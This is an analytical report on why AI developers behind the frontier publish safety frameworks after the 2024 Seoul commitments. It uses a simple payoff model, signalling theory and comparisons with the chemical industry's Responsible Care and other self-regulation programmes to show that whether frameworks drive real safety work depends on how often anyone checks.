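# Why companies behind the AI frontier publish safety frameworks: the commercial and diplomatic incentives

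## The companies, their promise and their documents

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Severe risk means harm on a very large scale, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. The US developer Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more have since promised the same. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to that month's version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

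Six of the twelve companies, Cohere, Naver, G42, Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA, are follower developers, meaning that they train general-purpose models less capable than the most advanced ones of the day. All six published safety frameworks, even though the leading developers had devised such documents for more dangerous models. Few people thought that the followers' models could cause harm on the scale these frameworks address. When Cohere (2025) announced its own framework, it said that it was "not focused on speculative risks". The law doesn't explain much either, because most risk management initiatives in the industry are still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

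Foresight may partly explain this, since a company behind the frontier can catch up and safeguards take time to build. But a framework also takes staff time and makes promises that critics can hold the company to. A company with little danger to manage presumably expected some other benefit, such as standing at international summits, closer ties to governments, sales to cautious customers, protection for a large brand, or goodwill with regulators. How much safety work these benefits can encourage depends on what the people who grant them look at first.

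### What a framework contains

Frameworks differ a good deal in length and detail, but most follow a similar logic. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, divides that logic into identifying and assessing risk, mitigating risk, and governance.

The developer first names the risks it will watch. G42 lists two, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. For each risk, the developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. One of Amazon's thresholds is a model whose interactive instruction would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Most thresholds are descriptions like this, so somebody has to judge whether a test result meets them. Microsoft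 argues that qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while the science is young. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instead uses a numerical threshold and accepts a model for deployment if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That figure is easy to check, but it measures how often the model refuses, so an outsider learns little from it about what the model could do if it complied.

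Tests come next, before release and often at intervals afterwards. Testers should try to draw out the model's full ability, because a half-hearted test makes a model look safer than it is. If a result reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the file of numbers produced by training, which a thief could copy and run. Others limit what users can obtain, through trained refusals, filters on questions and answers, or access for vetted customers only. A framework may also state when the company will stop releasing or training a model because its safeguards fall short. Governance rules set out who makes these decisions. Cohere's framework (2025) leaves the final decision on a release to its chief scientist, while NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) gives the board of directors the final say on AI safety.

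METR found deployment safeguards and some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks, but capability thresholds in only nine. The three without them are from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, all follower developers. This gap matters because if a company hasn't named a level of dangerous ability, it is hard to say which test result would oblige it to act.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, on 21 May 2024. NVIDIA joined after the original sixteen signatories. The UK government last added new names to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025.

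*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs between an opening statement and a closing definition. In the opening, the signatories promise to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. Only some of them met the deadline. Each company was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose such a risk. It was also to describe its safeguards and assign roles and sufficient resources to the work.

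The strongest promise is in Paragraph IV, which commits a company "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold. Under Paragraph VII, companies are to report publicly on how they carry out the other commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. They are also to share fuller detail with their home governments and other trusted parties.

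Each signatory picks its own thresholds and measures its own models against them. Under the commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, but nobody is appointed to do so and there is no penalty for a breach.

Under the closing definition, every reference to a model or system in the commitments covers only frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company whose best model trails the leaders by a year therefore has nothing to assess under paragraph I, nothing to hold back under paragraph IV and almost nothing to report under paragraph VII. Some loose undertakings still apply to it, such as working towards information sharing. The promise to publish a framework also applies, because it binds the companies by name and contains no exemption for those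 behind the frontier. The company's other duties would take effect only if it caught up.

The definition also has a consequence that bears more directly on safety. A model counts as frontier AI by comparison with its rivals, even though its ability to help with a weapon does not depend on them. A 2026 model from a trailing company could surpass every model that existed when the companies signed and still fall outside the text, because the leaders have moved further ahead.

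Not every company that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework did so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and notes that IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices. Cohere and G42 could also have published nothing, so the promise cannot be the whole reason they published.

### Six follower developers

The six companies have little in common as businesses. The table gives their frameworks as METR listed them in December 2025, with Naver's later version added.

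| Company | Main business | Safety framework | Where its own models stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere (Canada) | AI models and tools for businesses and governments | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Command family, built to run on customers' own computers; Command A+ dates from May 2026 |
| Naver (South Korea) | Search, shopping and other online services | AI Safety Framework, version 2.0 since July 2026 | HyperCLOVA X family; its services now combine several models |
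| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | AI services, cloud computing and data centres | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Jais family, built for Arabic and English |
| Amazon (United States) | Online retail and cloud computing | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Nova family, offered on its cloud beside other developers' models |
| Microsoft (United States) | Software and cloud computing | Frontier Governance Framework | MAI and Phi families, beside the OpenAI models it resells |
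| NVIDIA (United States) | Chips for AI | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Nemotron family, with weights that anyone can download |

None of the six companies trains the leading model of late 2026. A model that trails the leaders is not frontier AI under the Seoul definition, but five of the six use the word "frontier" in the titles of their frameworks.

Marchandon reported on 16 September 2026, in *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*, that Cohere had signed an agreement to merge with the German firm Aleph Alpha. Aleph Alpha once trained large models and now concentrates on software for deploying them. The merged business would keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The deal still needed regulatory approval.

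Naver has more organisation behind AI safety than it had in 2024, but its framework now contains fewer written duties about severe risk. The original framework, NAVER (2024), named two dangers, loss of control and misuse, for instance to develop biochemical weapons. Naver planned to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold. Version 2.0 drops loss of control, the weapons example and the three-month cycle, and shifts the focus from the model to the services built on it, such as a shopping assistant. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) links this shift to Naver's strategy of putting AI into its existing products. The company now sorts risks by whether they threaten life and physical safety, economic value or fair treatment. It also set up a dedicated AI Safety Center in March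 2026 and requires an impact assessment before it launches a high-impact service in a sensitive field.

### Low risk and low effort

A safety framework may be short and have few specific duties because the company's models pose little severe risk. That is proportionate, since heavy safeguards around a weak model would waste money that could go to real problems. But an empty framework, one the company put little effort into, can look much the same on the page. To tell them apart, an outsider needs to know whether the company has tested its models, what it found, and at what point stricter duties would apply.

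Cohere argues that its models pose little risk. Its customers are businesses, which control what staff may do with company systems, so it considers it unlikely that someone will use its models to write malware, though the damage could be very high. It also criticizes existing studies of AI and biological weapons for overlooking the steps an attacker must complete after obtaining information, and for not systematically comparing language models with other sources such as the internet. For these reasons, Cohere sets aside catastrophic-risk thresholds and concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

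The argument about customers is somewhat persuasive for a model that runs inside a bank, but much less so for Command A+, which Cohere released under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence lets anyone run and alter the model without an employer's oversight. Cohere considers a model acceptable for release when evaluations show no significant regressions from earlier versions, but a new model could pass that test while gaining a dangerous ability that none of its predecessors had. Cohere does address the risks its customers worry about, including through independent penetration tests, in which outside specialists try to break into its software. It also gives reasons for thinking the danger of severe harm is small, but offers no measurements of its own models to support them.

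A follower developer could supply that measurement cheaply, and METR has drafted a document to show how. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are substantially behind the leaders. Under it, the company treats a model as safe to develop and deploy, as far as catastrophic risk goes, while three conditions hold:

- the model scores below fixed limits on tests of general ability, such as exam questions, mathematics and programming;
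- it scores below further limits on tests related to biological weapons, hacking and AI research;
- the company has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

METR's template leaves the limits blank for the company to fill in and prints reference scores beside them. On ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures, human experts score 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and the older GPT-4o 57.4%. The company should choose a limit significantly below such scores because, as METR acknowledges, simple benchmarks are only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities. A model that does badly on questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide a novice through the work itself, but if a model does well, the company has to find out whether it can.

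Crossing any limit therefore brings the stricter part of the policy into force at once, and a designated team tells the chief executive, the outside auditor and the rest of the company. The company must run intensive tests for dangerous abilities, and repeat them at least every six months and whenever it trains a model with four times the effective computing power of the last one tested. Before training a larger model, it must write a safety case, a reasoned argument that its safeguards will be sufficient for the next step, and have a third party approve it. If the company cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's abilities, it halts further development.

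A company well below the limits has much less to do. It publishes its benchmark scores with each model release. Every three to six months it gives an outside auditor those scores and a forecast of when its models might cross the limits. An external organisation audits its compliance with the whole policy once a year, and employees can report breaches anonymously. An outsider can notice when any of these is missing.

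A company could fill in the template's blanks with limits so high that none of its models would ever reach them, and METR calls its drafts "illustrative only" in *Published company policies*. But the template improves on the Seoul commitments in one respect, because METR suggests basing the limits on the best models of early 2024, so they stay fixed as the frontier advances. A company behind the frontier that adopted such limits and kept improving its models might well have passed them by late 2026, which would have ended its claim to low risk by its own terms.

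Cost is a poor excuse for doing less, since METR chose the initial tests for their low cost and Cohere, the smallest company in the table, reported $240 million in annual recurring revenue for 2025. The leading developers have far more to spend, but they do not always reach this standard either. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, finds that the fuller frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) estimates that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would score 54%, triple the median.

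## When a reward pays for safety work and when it pays for a document

A follower developer can seek the rewards of a safety framework by doing the work behind it, which means running tests, putting named people in charge, letting thresholds bind its decisions and publishing results. Or it can publish the document and skip the work, which is document-only compliance. A company that cares only about the reward will do whichever leaves it better off, and that depends largely on whether the people who grant the reward check that the work was done.

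### A simple model of the choice

A small model makes the role of checking easier to see. Its numbers are an illustration and not an estimate of what any company earns or spends. It has five quantities:

- B is the reward a company gets when its audience believes it has a working framework. The audience is whoever grants the reward, such as a government or a customer.
- d is the cost of writing the document.
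- s is the cost of doing the work.
- q is the chance that the audience checks whether the company has done the work.
- L is the further loss the company suffers if a check shows that its document is empty.

A company that does the work pays both costs and keeps the reward whether or not anyone checks, so it ends up with B − d − s. A company that only writes the document keeps the reward if nobody checks. If somebody does, it forfeits the reward and suffers the loss as well. On average it ends up with (1 − q)B − qL − d. The work therefore pays better when

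q(B + L) > s

The left side is the average cost of being exposed for a company with an empty document, and the right side is the cost of avoiding that exposure. The cost of writing the document appears on neither side because the company pays it either way.

Suppose B is 10, L is 5, d is 0.5 and s is 6. The two choices are then equally good when q is 6/15, or 0.4. If the audience checks one time in twenty, the empty document is worth 8.75 and the work is worth 3.5. If it checks half the time, the empty document is worth 2 and the work is still worth 3.5. The company has the same managers, models and costs in both cases, and only how often the audience checks is different.

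A check counts towards q, the chance of catching an empty framework, only if such a framework would fail it. An official who confirms only that every company has published something leaves q at zero, because an empty framework would pass. An analyst who compares the texts can find missing thresholds or vague duties, but sees only what the companies chose to write. To find out whether anyone did the safety work, the audience needs access to test records, results, or the people who decide on releases. Even then, it may miss some empty frameworks. If it examines half of the companies and catches one in five of the empty frameworks it examines, q is 0.1.

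A larger reward does little to make up for weak checking. With q at 0.05, the reward and the loss together would have to exceed 120, eight times the 15 assumed here, before doing the work became the better choice. Doubling the reward from 10 to 20 only narrows the empty document's advantage from 5.25 to 4.75. It also makes an empty document more attractive to companies that had not planned to publish anything.

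More checking can also lead a company to publish nothing instead of doing the work. Publishing nothing yields zero, and with these numbers an empty document yields less than zero once q passes about 0.63. A company whose work costs 6 will have switched to doing the work well before then. But if the work costs 12, doing it would leave the company 2.5 worse off than publishing nothing, so it withdraws when checks become frequent. An audience that also wants many participants therefore has a reason to check less.

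### Low risk makes honest work cheap

The expected cost of safety work depends on how close a company's models are to a dangerous level of ability. The company pays for testing now, but it pays for strong safeguards only if a model reaches a capability threshold. If testing costs 1, safeguards cost 50 and the chance of reaching a threshold is 0.1, then the expected cost, s, is 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6, as before.

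A follower developer may have a much smaller chance of getting there. If the chance is 0.02, s falls to 2 and the break-even q falls to about 0.13. The table compares the payoffs, with everything else unchanged.

| Chance of a check (q) | Document only | Doing the work, 0.1 chance of reaching a threshold | Doing the work, 0.02 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.75 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.2 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
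| 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.7 | −1 | 3.5 | 7.5 |

When the audience checks one time in five, the low-risk company does the work and the higher-risk company does not. Low risk may justify a light framework, but it also makes the remaining work cheap, so it doesn't explain skipping the tests too. If a low-risk company publishes an empty framework, the most likely explanation is that it doesn't expect anyone to check. The reward may also be very small. With a reward of 1 and a loss of 0.5, a company would have no reason to spend 2 on the work even if it were certain to be checked.

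The split also exposes a timing problem. A check today can confirm that the company has run its tests, but not that it would spend 50 on safeguards if a model reached a threshold. At that point, the company would weigh a certain cost of 50 against a reward and a loss that together come to 15, so it would do better to break the promise even if everyone were watching. It would have reason to keep the promise only if the stakes had grown by then, for instance because customers would leave or a new law punished the breach.

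Several things that matter in real companies are missing from the model:

- **Staff values.** Some managers and engineers would do the work without a reward because they think severe risks are real. For them, an empty document has a cost that no outsider imposes.
- **Recruitment.** Researchers who care about safety may avoid a company that neglects it. Once inside, they can see whether the framework is real, so they are much harder to fool than a customer.
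- **Learning.** Testing teaches a company about its own product and gives its staff practice before the results become dangerous. Some of the cost of the work is therefore an investment.
- **Growth in capability.** A company that expects to catch up should expect its chance of reaching a threshold to rise. This makes the full promise more expensive, but it also makes early preparation more valuable.

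The first three favour doing the work. Growth in capability could favour either choice, depending on whether the company plans for the day it catches up with the frontier or only for the next summit. A company may also do only part of the work, running a few easy tests and leaving out the expensive ones. The model is most useful for comparing rewards, since a company's values and need for staff stay much the same whichever audience it has in mind.

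### What makes a signal believable

Most audiences cannot inspect the work, so they have to infer its quality from something they can see. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 when such an inference is reasonable, using education as his example. Employers cannot observe how able an applicant is, but if able people find it easier than others to earn a degree, a degree is evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful. If everyone could earn the degree with the same small effort, everyone would, and employers would learn nothing from it.

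Writing a safety framework takes about the same effort whether or not the company intends to follow it, and a newcomer can borrow the structure from published ones. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI developers show good intentions, calls this problem "fakeability", or how hard it is to send a signal without performing the action that goes with it. The paper also considers how the meaning of a signal shifts over time under perverse incentives. Safety frameworks would probably become weaker signals as empty documents accumulate, because audiences would have less reason to be impressed by the next one. A careful company would then gain less from publishing.

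*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the theory of signals to AI. It was written mainly for policymakers, but its idea of a costly signal applies equally to companies. CSET describes a credible signal as a pledge or action that will bring the sender political, reputational or financial harm if the sender backs down.

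Spence's student has to earn the degree in advance, whereas a company that makes a pledge is penalized only if it breaks that pledge. A framework that takes almost no effort to write can therefore still be a costly signal if somebody would notice a breach and respond to it. In the model, the expected penalty for an empty document is q(B + L), which is zero when q is zero, so a public promise has very little credibility if nobody is watching.

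Outsiders can verify some signals without an inspection. One example in CSET's report is Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its model Claude until another company had put out a similarly capable product. Anyone could see that Claude was not on the market, and Anthropic gave up a head start that a company interested only in sales would have wanted to keep. A developer behind the frontier cannot copy this signal because it has no lead to give up.

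A company behind the frontier also reveals little about its intentions by promising to withhold a dangerous model. Suppose keeping the promise would cost 50 once a company's model reached the danger threshold. A leading developer with a 50% chance of reaching it has an expected cost of 25, while a follower with a 2% chance has an expected cost of 1. The follower's willingness to sign mostly shows that it doesn't expect to catch up soon, so an audience should be less impressed by the same promise from a company further behind.

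Test results are a better signal for these companies. A company that has already run the tests can publish its scores with little extra work, while one that has not must either run them or invent the figures. Inventing figures is riskier than writing vague sentences, because others can repeat a benchmark on any model they can use, and a false score is hard to pass off as a difference of interpretation.

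CSET warns of tensions between transparency, privacy and security. These are sharp for severe risks, because a full account of how a model could help an attacker might itself help one. A company may therefore have good reason to keep some results private, but a company with no results can give the same reason. A company that has results could prove it by showing them in confidence to a qualified outsider.

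### When policy and practice come apart

A company can end up with an empty framework without anyone deciding it should be empty. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal structures because others expect them to. These structures bring legitimacy but may fit badly with the daily work, so the organisation keeps the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

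An AI company could, without lying to anyone, publish a safety framework that has no effect on what it releases. The public policy team might write the framework before a summit and believe every word of it. But the engineers who train and release models follow their own schedule and checklist, and nobody gives them the authority or budget to change either.

The right remedy depends on the cause. If managers are weighing the risk of exposure, raising that risk should change their minds. If the framework has never reached the engineers, a questionnaire about company policy won't help much, because the policy team will answer it truthfully from the document. More demands of this kind may even produce more documents. A useful check would be to follow one release and establish who tested the model, what they found and who could have stopped the release.

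### The chemical industry's pledge

Safety frameworks are so new that it is hard to tell whether they change companies' behaviour, but older industries have longer records of similar promises. One of the closest parallels is Responsible Care, a programme that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created in October 1989.

An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a firm could do little to improve its reputation alone. The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

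The codes specified what kinds of activity companies should carry out but not what results they should achieve. The code on pollution called for ongoing reductions in waste but set no amount. A firm could have complied by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to verify the report, and the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

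King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the members became cleaner, using the annual reports on toxic chemical releases that US law requires factories above a certain size to file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of alcohol. Large plants also emit more than small ones, so King and Lenox estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit in its part of the industry that year, and measured how far each facility was above or below that level. They then averaged these scores across each firm's facilities to show how clean the firm was compared with its peers.

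The firms that joined were already dirtier than their peers. They were also larger, more dependent on chemicals and better known. King and Lenox measured how well known each company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands. The pattern fits the idea that firms joined to protect themselves, since a heavy polluter has more to fear from regulators and lawsuits and can use its membership to argue that it follows accepted practice.

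Members did not improve faster than other firms either. In the main comparison they improved more slowly, by roughly a ninth of the usual year-to-year variation between firms. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that removes every fixed difference between firms, the effect was no longer statistically significant. That method relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them, so it is safer to conclude that they found no sign of a benefit than that the programme made its members worse.

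The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but almost all of the acceleration after 1990 came from firms outside the programme. Their annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while that of members rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the firms that had not joined, which would be a benefit, though the programme was meant to improve its members.

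Their study has several weaknesses. The statistical models account for only a small part of the variation between firms. Members may have looked dirtier than other firms because they reported their emissions more fully. The codes also covered worker safety and how suppliers and customers handled products, so members may have improved in ways that emissions data don't measure.

Responsible Care still has much in common with the Seoul commitments. Under both, companies set their own targets, judge their own progress and face little risk of expulsion. King and Lenox also observe that the chemical industry organised itself to protect its reputation, which a trade body can do by improving public perception without reducing pollution. Several of the rewards for safety frameworks likewise depend on perception.

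The comparison is weaker in other respects. The firms that joined Responsible Care polluted more than their peers, whereas the follower AI developers probably pose less severe risks than the leaders. The followers therefore have less need for protection from blame, so the finding about dirty firms should not be applied to them. There are also far fewer AI developers, which makes it easier for members to monitor one another.

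The largest difference is that King and Lenox had ten years of emissions reports that firms were legally required to file. Nobody keeps a comparable record of dangerous abilities in AI models, measured the same way for companies with and without a framework, so if the frameworks were having no effect, it would be very hard to show. In the model, q is therefore probably lower for AI developers than it was for chemical firms, which did not do especially well.

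### What happened when somebody was watching

Self-regulation has worked better elsewhere. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the US nuclear industry set up to oversee its own plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, and government regulation limited the competition between them. It could also call on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant. In one of those cases, the commission ordered a shutdown.

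Like the nuclear industry, AI has few companies, but they compete fiercely, and an industry body seldom has a regulator to turn to. Nuclear operators also knew that an accident at any plant would threaten all the others. AI companies may feel the same about a disaster, but a company that weighs only its own share of the damage will still do too little to prevent one. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often bears the cost when one firm fails to regulate itself. In the model, L is the company's own loss, which may be far smaller than the harm to everyone else.

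Responsible Care moved towards outside checks. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal government report, his work with Lenox had directly helped the programme achieve its promise. King is not a neutral source on this, but the account is plausible because the study compared members' records with their claims, which the association had not done. He adds that effective programmes tend to have impartial checks on compliance and outside pressure, either from campaign groups or from the threat of government regulation.

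Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which ones followed through on commitments to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through, even though they most needed reform.

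So far this fits the model, in which more checking leads to more work. But Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when they made them without an explicit threat of sanctions, whereas in the model a larger penalty can only help. One explanation is that a threat brings in reluctant firms, which promise whatever will make it go away. Another is that people feel more bound by commitments they chose freely. Either way, it helps to know whether a company wrote its framework on its own initiative or under pressure, and how closely anyone monitored the company afterwards.

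These results apply only partly to AI. The facilities made their voluntary commitments on top of a detailed law that inspectors enforced, while most follower developers made theirs with no such law in place. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement, so their study gives little reason to expect a framework to be enough by itself. The importance of a company's record does seem to carry over. An AI developer that has kept smaller safety promises deserves more trust with larger ones, although few followers have had the chance to build such a record on severe risks.

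Customers can also do some of the monitoring. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, studied Chinese firms certified to international management standards, which set out how a company should organise its work. Compliance varied even among these certified firms. They chose how far to comply based on what their customers preferred, how closely customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from customers. These three factors correspond closely to the reward, the chance of a check and the loss in the model.

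This is encouraging for AI companies that sell to demanding businesses, but only on matters the customers care about. A buyer suffers directly if a supplier's goods are faulty or its software leaks data, but if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the company. A customer could therefore monitor its supplier carefully for years without asking about severe risk.

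An outsider may learn little from even a formal certificate. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, examined facilities certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. On average, their environmental performance was no better than that of uncertified facilities. Only those that had implemented the standard well performed better.

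A simple comparison of AI companies with and without frameworks might show no benefit even if some frameworks were working well, because the empty ones would lower the average. The ISO result doesn't prove that the standard caused the better performance, since well-run facilities may be better at both paperwork and controlling pollution. An ISO certificate at least requires an outside auditor, unlike the Seoul commitments, so it would be surprising if AI companies followed their frameworks more faithfully than these facilities followed the standard.

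Stronger pressure may not produce steady improvement either. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study of Greek firms during the country's economic crisis, links the intensity of outside pressure to how deeply firms absorbed the standard, but proposes that the relationship may not be linear. This fits Short and Toffel's finding about explicit threats and is a reason not to take the model's break-even point too literally.

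Hiring an auditor also shifts part of the problem to the auditor's credibility. Johnston, in a working paper for Harvard's Kennedy School, considers whether private certifiers could supply the honest information that companies have an incentive to hold back. He objects that this only raises the question of why anyone should believe the certifier, and turns to legal liability for false or misleading statements. The same objection would apply to an audit of a safety framework. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the auditor loses nothing by approving an empty document, the audit increases d and barely changes q.

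## Summit standing and the deadline between Seoul and Paris

Governments that host AI summits want many participants, so they have little reason to check them closely. The first summit was held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, followed by Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. For most follower developers, a place at these meetings was probably the earliest reward for promising a safety framework.

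### An invitation, a list and a date

The Seoul hosts invited selected companies to join governments, academics and civil society groups. On the opening day they named the sixteen original signatories, which had just under nine months to publish their frameworks before everyone met again in Paris. A company that had not published one by then could expect awkward questions.

The companies gained public recognition on the first day. In *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government called them the most significant AI technology companies around the world, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, described them as "the world's leading AI companies". OpenAI and Google already had that reputation, but Cohere gained from being listed directly after Anthropic, and G42 directly after Google, in an announcement backed by two governments. The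 UK government also published statements from executives or advisers at thirteen of the sixteen companies.

Companies could use these statements to promote their own views. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, welcomed what he saw as a growing focus on disinformation, data security and bias, and wanted to prioritize the risks "most likely to create problems". Cohere's framework took a similar position nine months later, so a company could evidently sign a promise about severe risks without being very concerned about them.

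The summit also offered access to ministers, who met on the second day with what the UK government called key figures from industry. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* (2024) interprets the decision to hold a second summit as a sign that companies and governments wanted at least to be included in the discussions. Customers were another audience for the commitments. The cybersecurity company NCC Group, in *Global AI tech companies unite in historic safety commitments for AI development*, expected the commitments to help signatories keep customers' confidence, and thought they matched what most frontier companies were already doing.

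The hosts wanted a long and, above all, international list of companies. Eight of the sixteen had already made a promise at Bletchley about access to their models, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* describes that group as centred on the West. In Seoul the UK government could add companies from China and the United Arab Emirates, and it named one from each, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, before giving the full list. Sunak called the result a world first, and Michelle Donelan, his technology secretary, said the UK was a world leader in AI safety. South Korea, the co-host, used the summit to promise its own AI safety institute, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

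The British government already had reason to doubt that companies would keep summit promises. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let its AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three had not yet done so. Computer Weekly, in *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), asked the responsible department whether voluntary commitments were enough given this. The department treated the Seoul announcement as evidence of success, although most of the signatories had not yet published anything. It replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and called them a historic first.

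This order of events changes the incentives. In the earlier model, a company with an empty framework loses its reward, B, if a check exposes it. But much of the Seoul reward had already arrived in May 2024, and nobody could take back the headlines. If the company keeps B even when exposed, doing the work is better than publishing an empty framework only when qL > s. With L at 5 and s at 6, that condition fails even if a check is certain. For the low-risk company, whose work costs only 2, the break-even chance of a check rises from about 0.13 to 0.4.

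Publishing the document is a much easier decision. Writing it costs 0.5, and anyone can see whether it exists. A company that would lose 5 by missing the deadline should publish if it sees more than a one-in-ten chance that somebody important will notice the omission. This kind of deadline can therefore produce many documents without giving companies much reason to do the work behind them. The hosts could have strengthened the incentive by saving some of the praise for Paris and giving it only to companies that had published.

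### Who published, and when

MLex (2025) reported that the four later signatories joined only days before the Paris summit. The table shows what each of the twenty signatories published. It draws mainly on METR's December 2025 list, so it leaves out later revisions.

| Company | Home country | Listed as signatory | First published | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 21 May 2024 | September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy |
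| OpenAI | United States | 21 May 2024 | 2023 | Preparedness Framework |
| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company) | 21 May 2024 | By August 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Naver | South Korea | 21 May 2024 | 2024 | AI Safety Framework |
| Magic | United States | 7 February 2025 | 2024 | AGI Readiness Policy |
| Meta | United States | 21 May 2024 | February 2025 | Frontier AI Framework |
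| G42 | United Arab Emirates | 21 May 2024 | February 2025 | Frontier AI Safety Framework |
| Cohere | Canada | 21 May 2024 | February 2025 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework |
| Microsoft | United States | 21 May 2024 | February 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework |
| Amazon | United States | 21 May 2024 | February 2025 | Frontier Model Safety Framework |
| xAI | United States | 21 May 2024 | February 2025 | Risk Management Framework, at first a draft |
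| NVIDIA | United States | 7 February 2025 | By March 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment |
| IBM | United States | 21 May 2024 | By March 2025 | Summary of existing governance practices |
| Samsung | South Korea | 21 May 2024 | By March 2025 | AI Safety Framework for AI on its devices |
| Inflection AI | United States | 21 May 2024 | None by December 2025 | – |
| Mistral AI | France | 21 May 2024 | None by December 2025 | – |
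| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | 21 May 2024 | None by December 2025 | – |
| Zhipu AI | China | 21 May 2024 | None by December 2025 | – |
| MiniMax | China | 7 February 2025 | None by December 2025 | – |
| 01.AI | China | 7 February 2025 | None by December 2025 | – |

Six of the twelve frameworks appeared in February 2025, the month of the deadline. Four of those six came from follower developers: G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon. NVIDIA joined the list just before the summit and published soon after it. An early version of METR's list shows NVIDIA without a framework, but by March 2025 METR counted it among the twelve companies that had one. Of the six follower developers, only Naver published well before the deadline.

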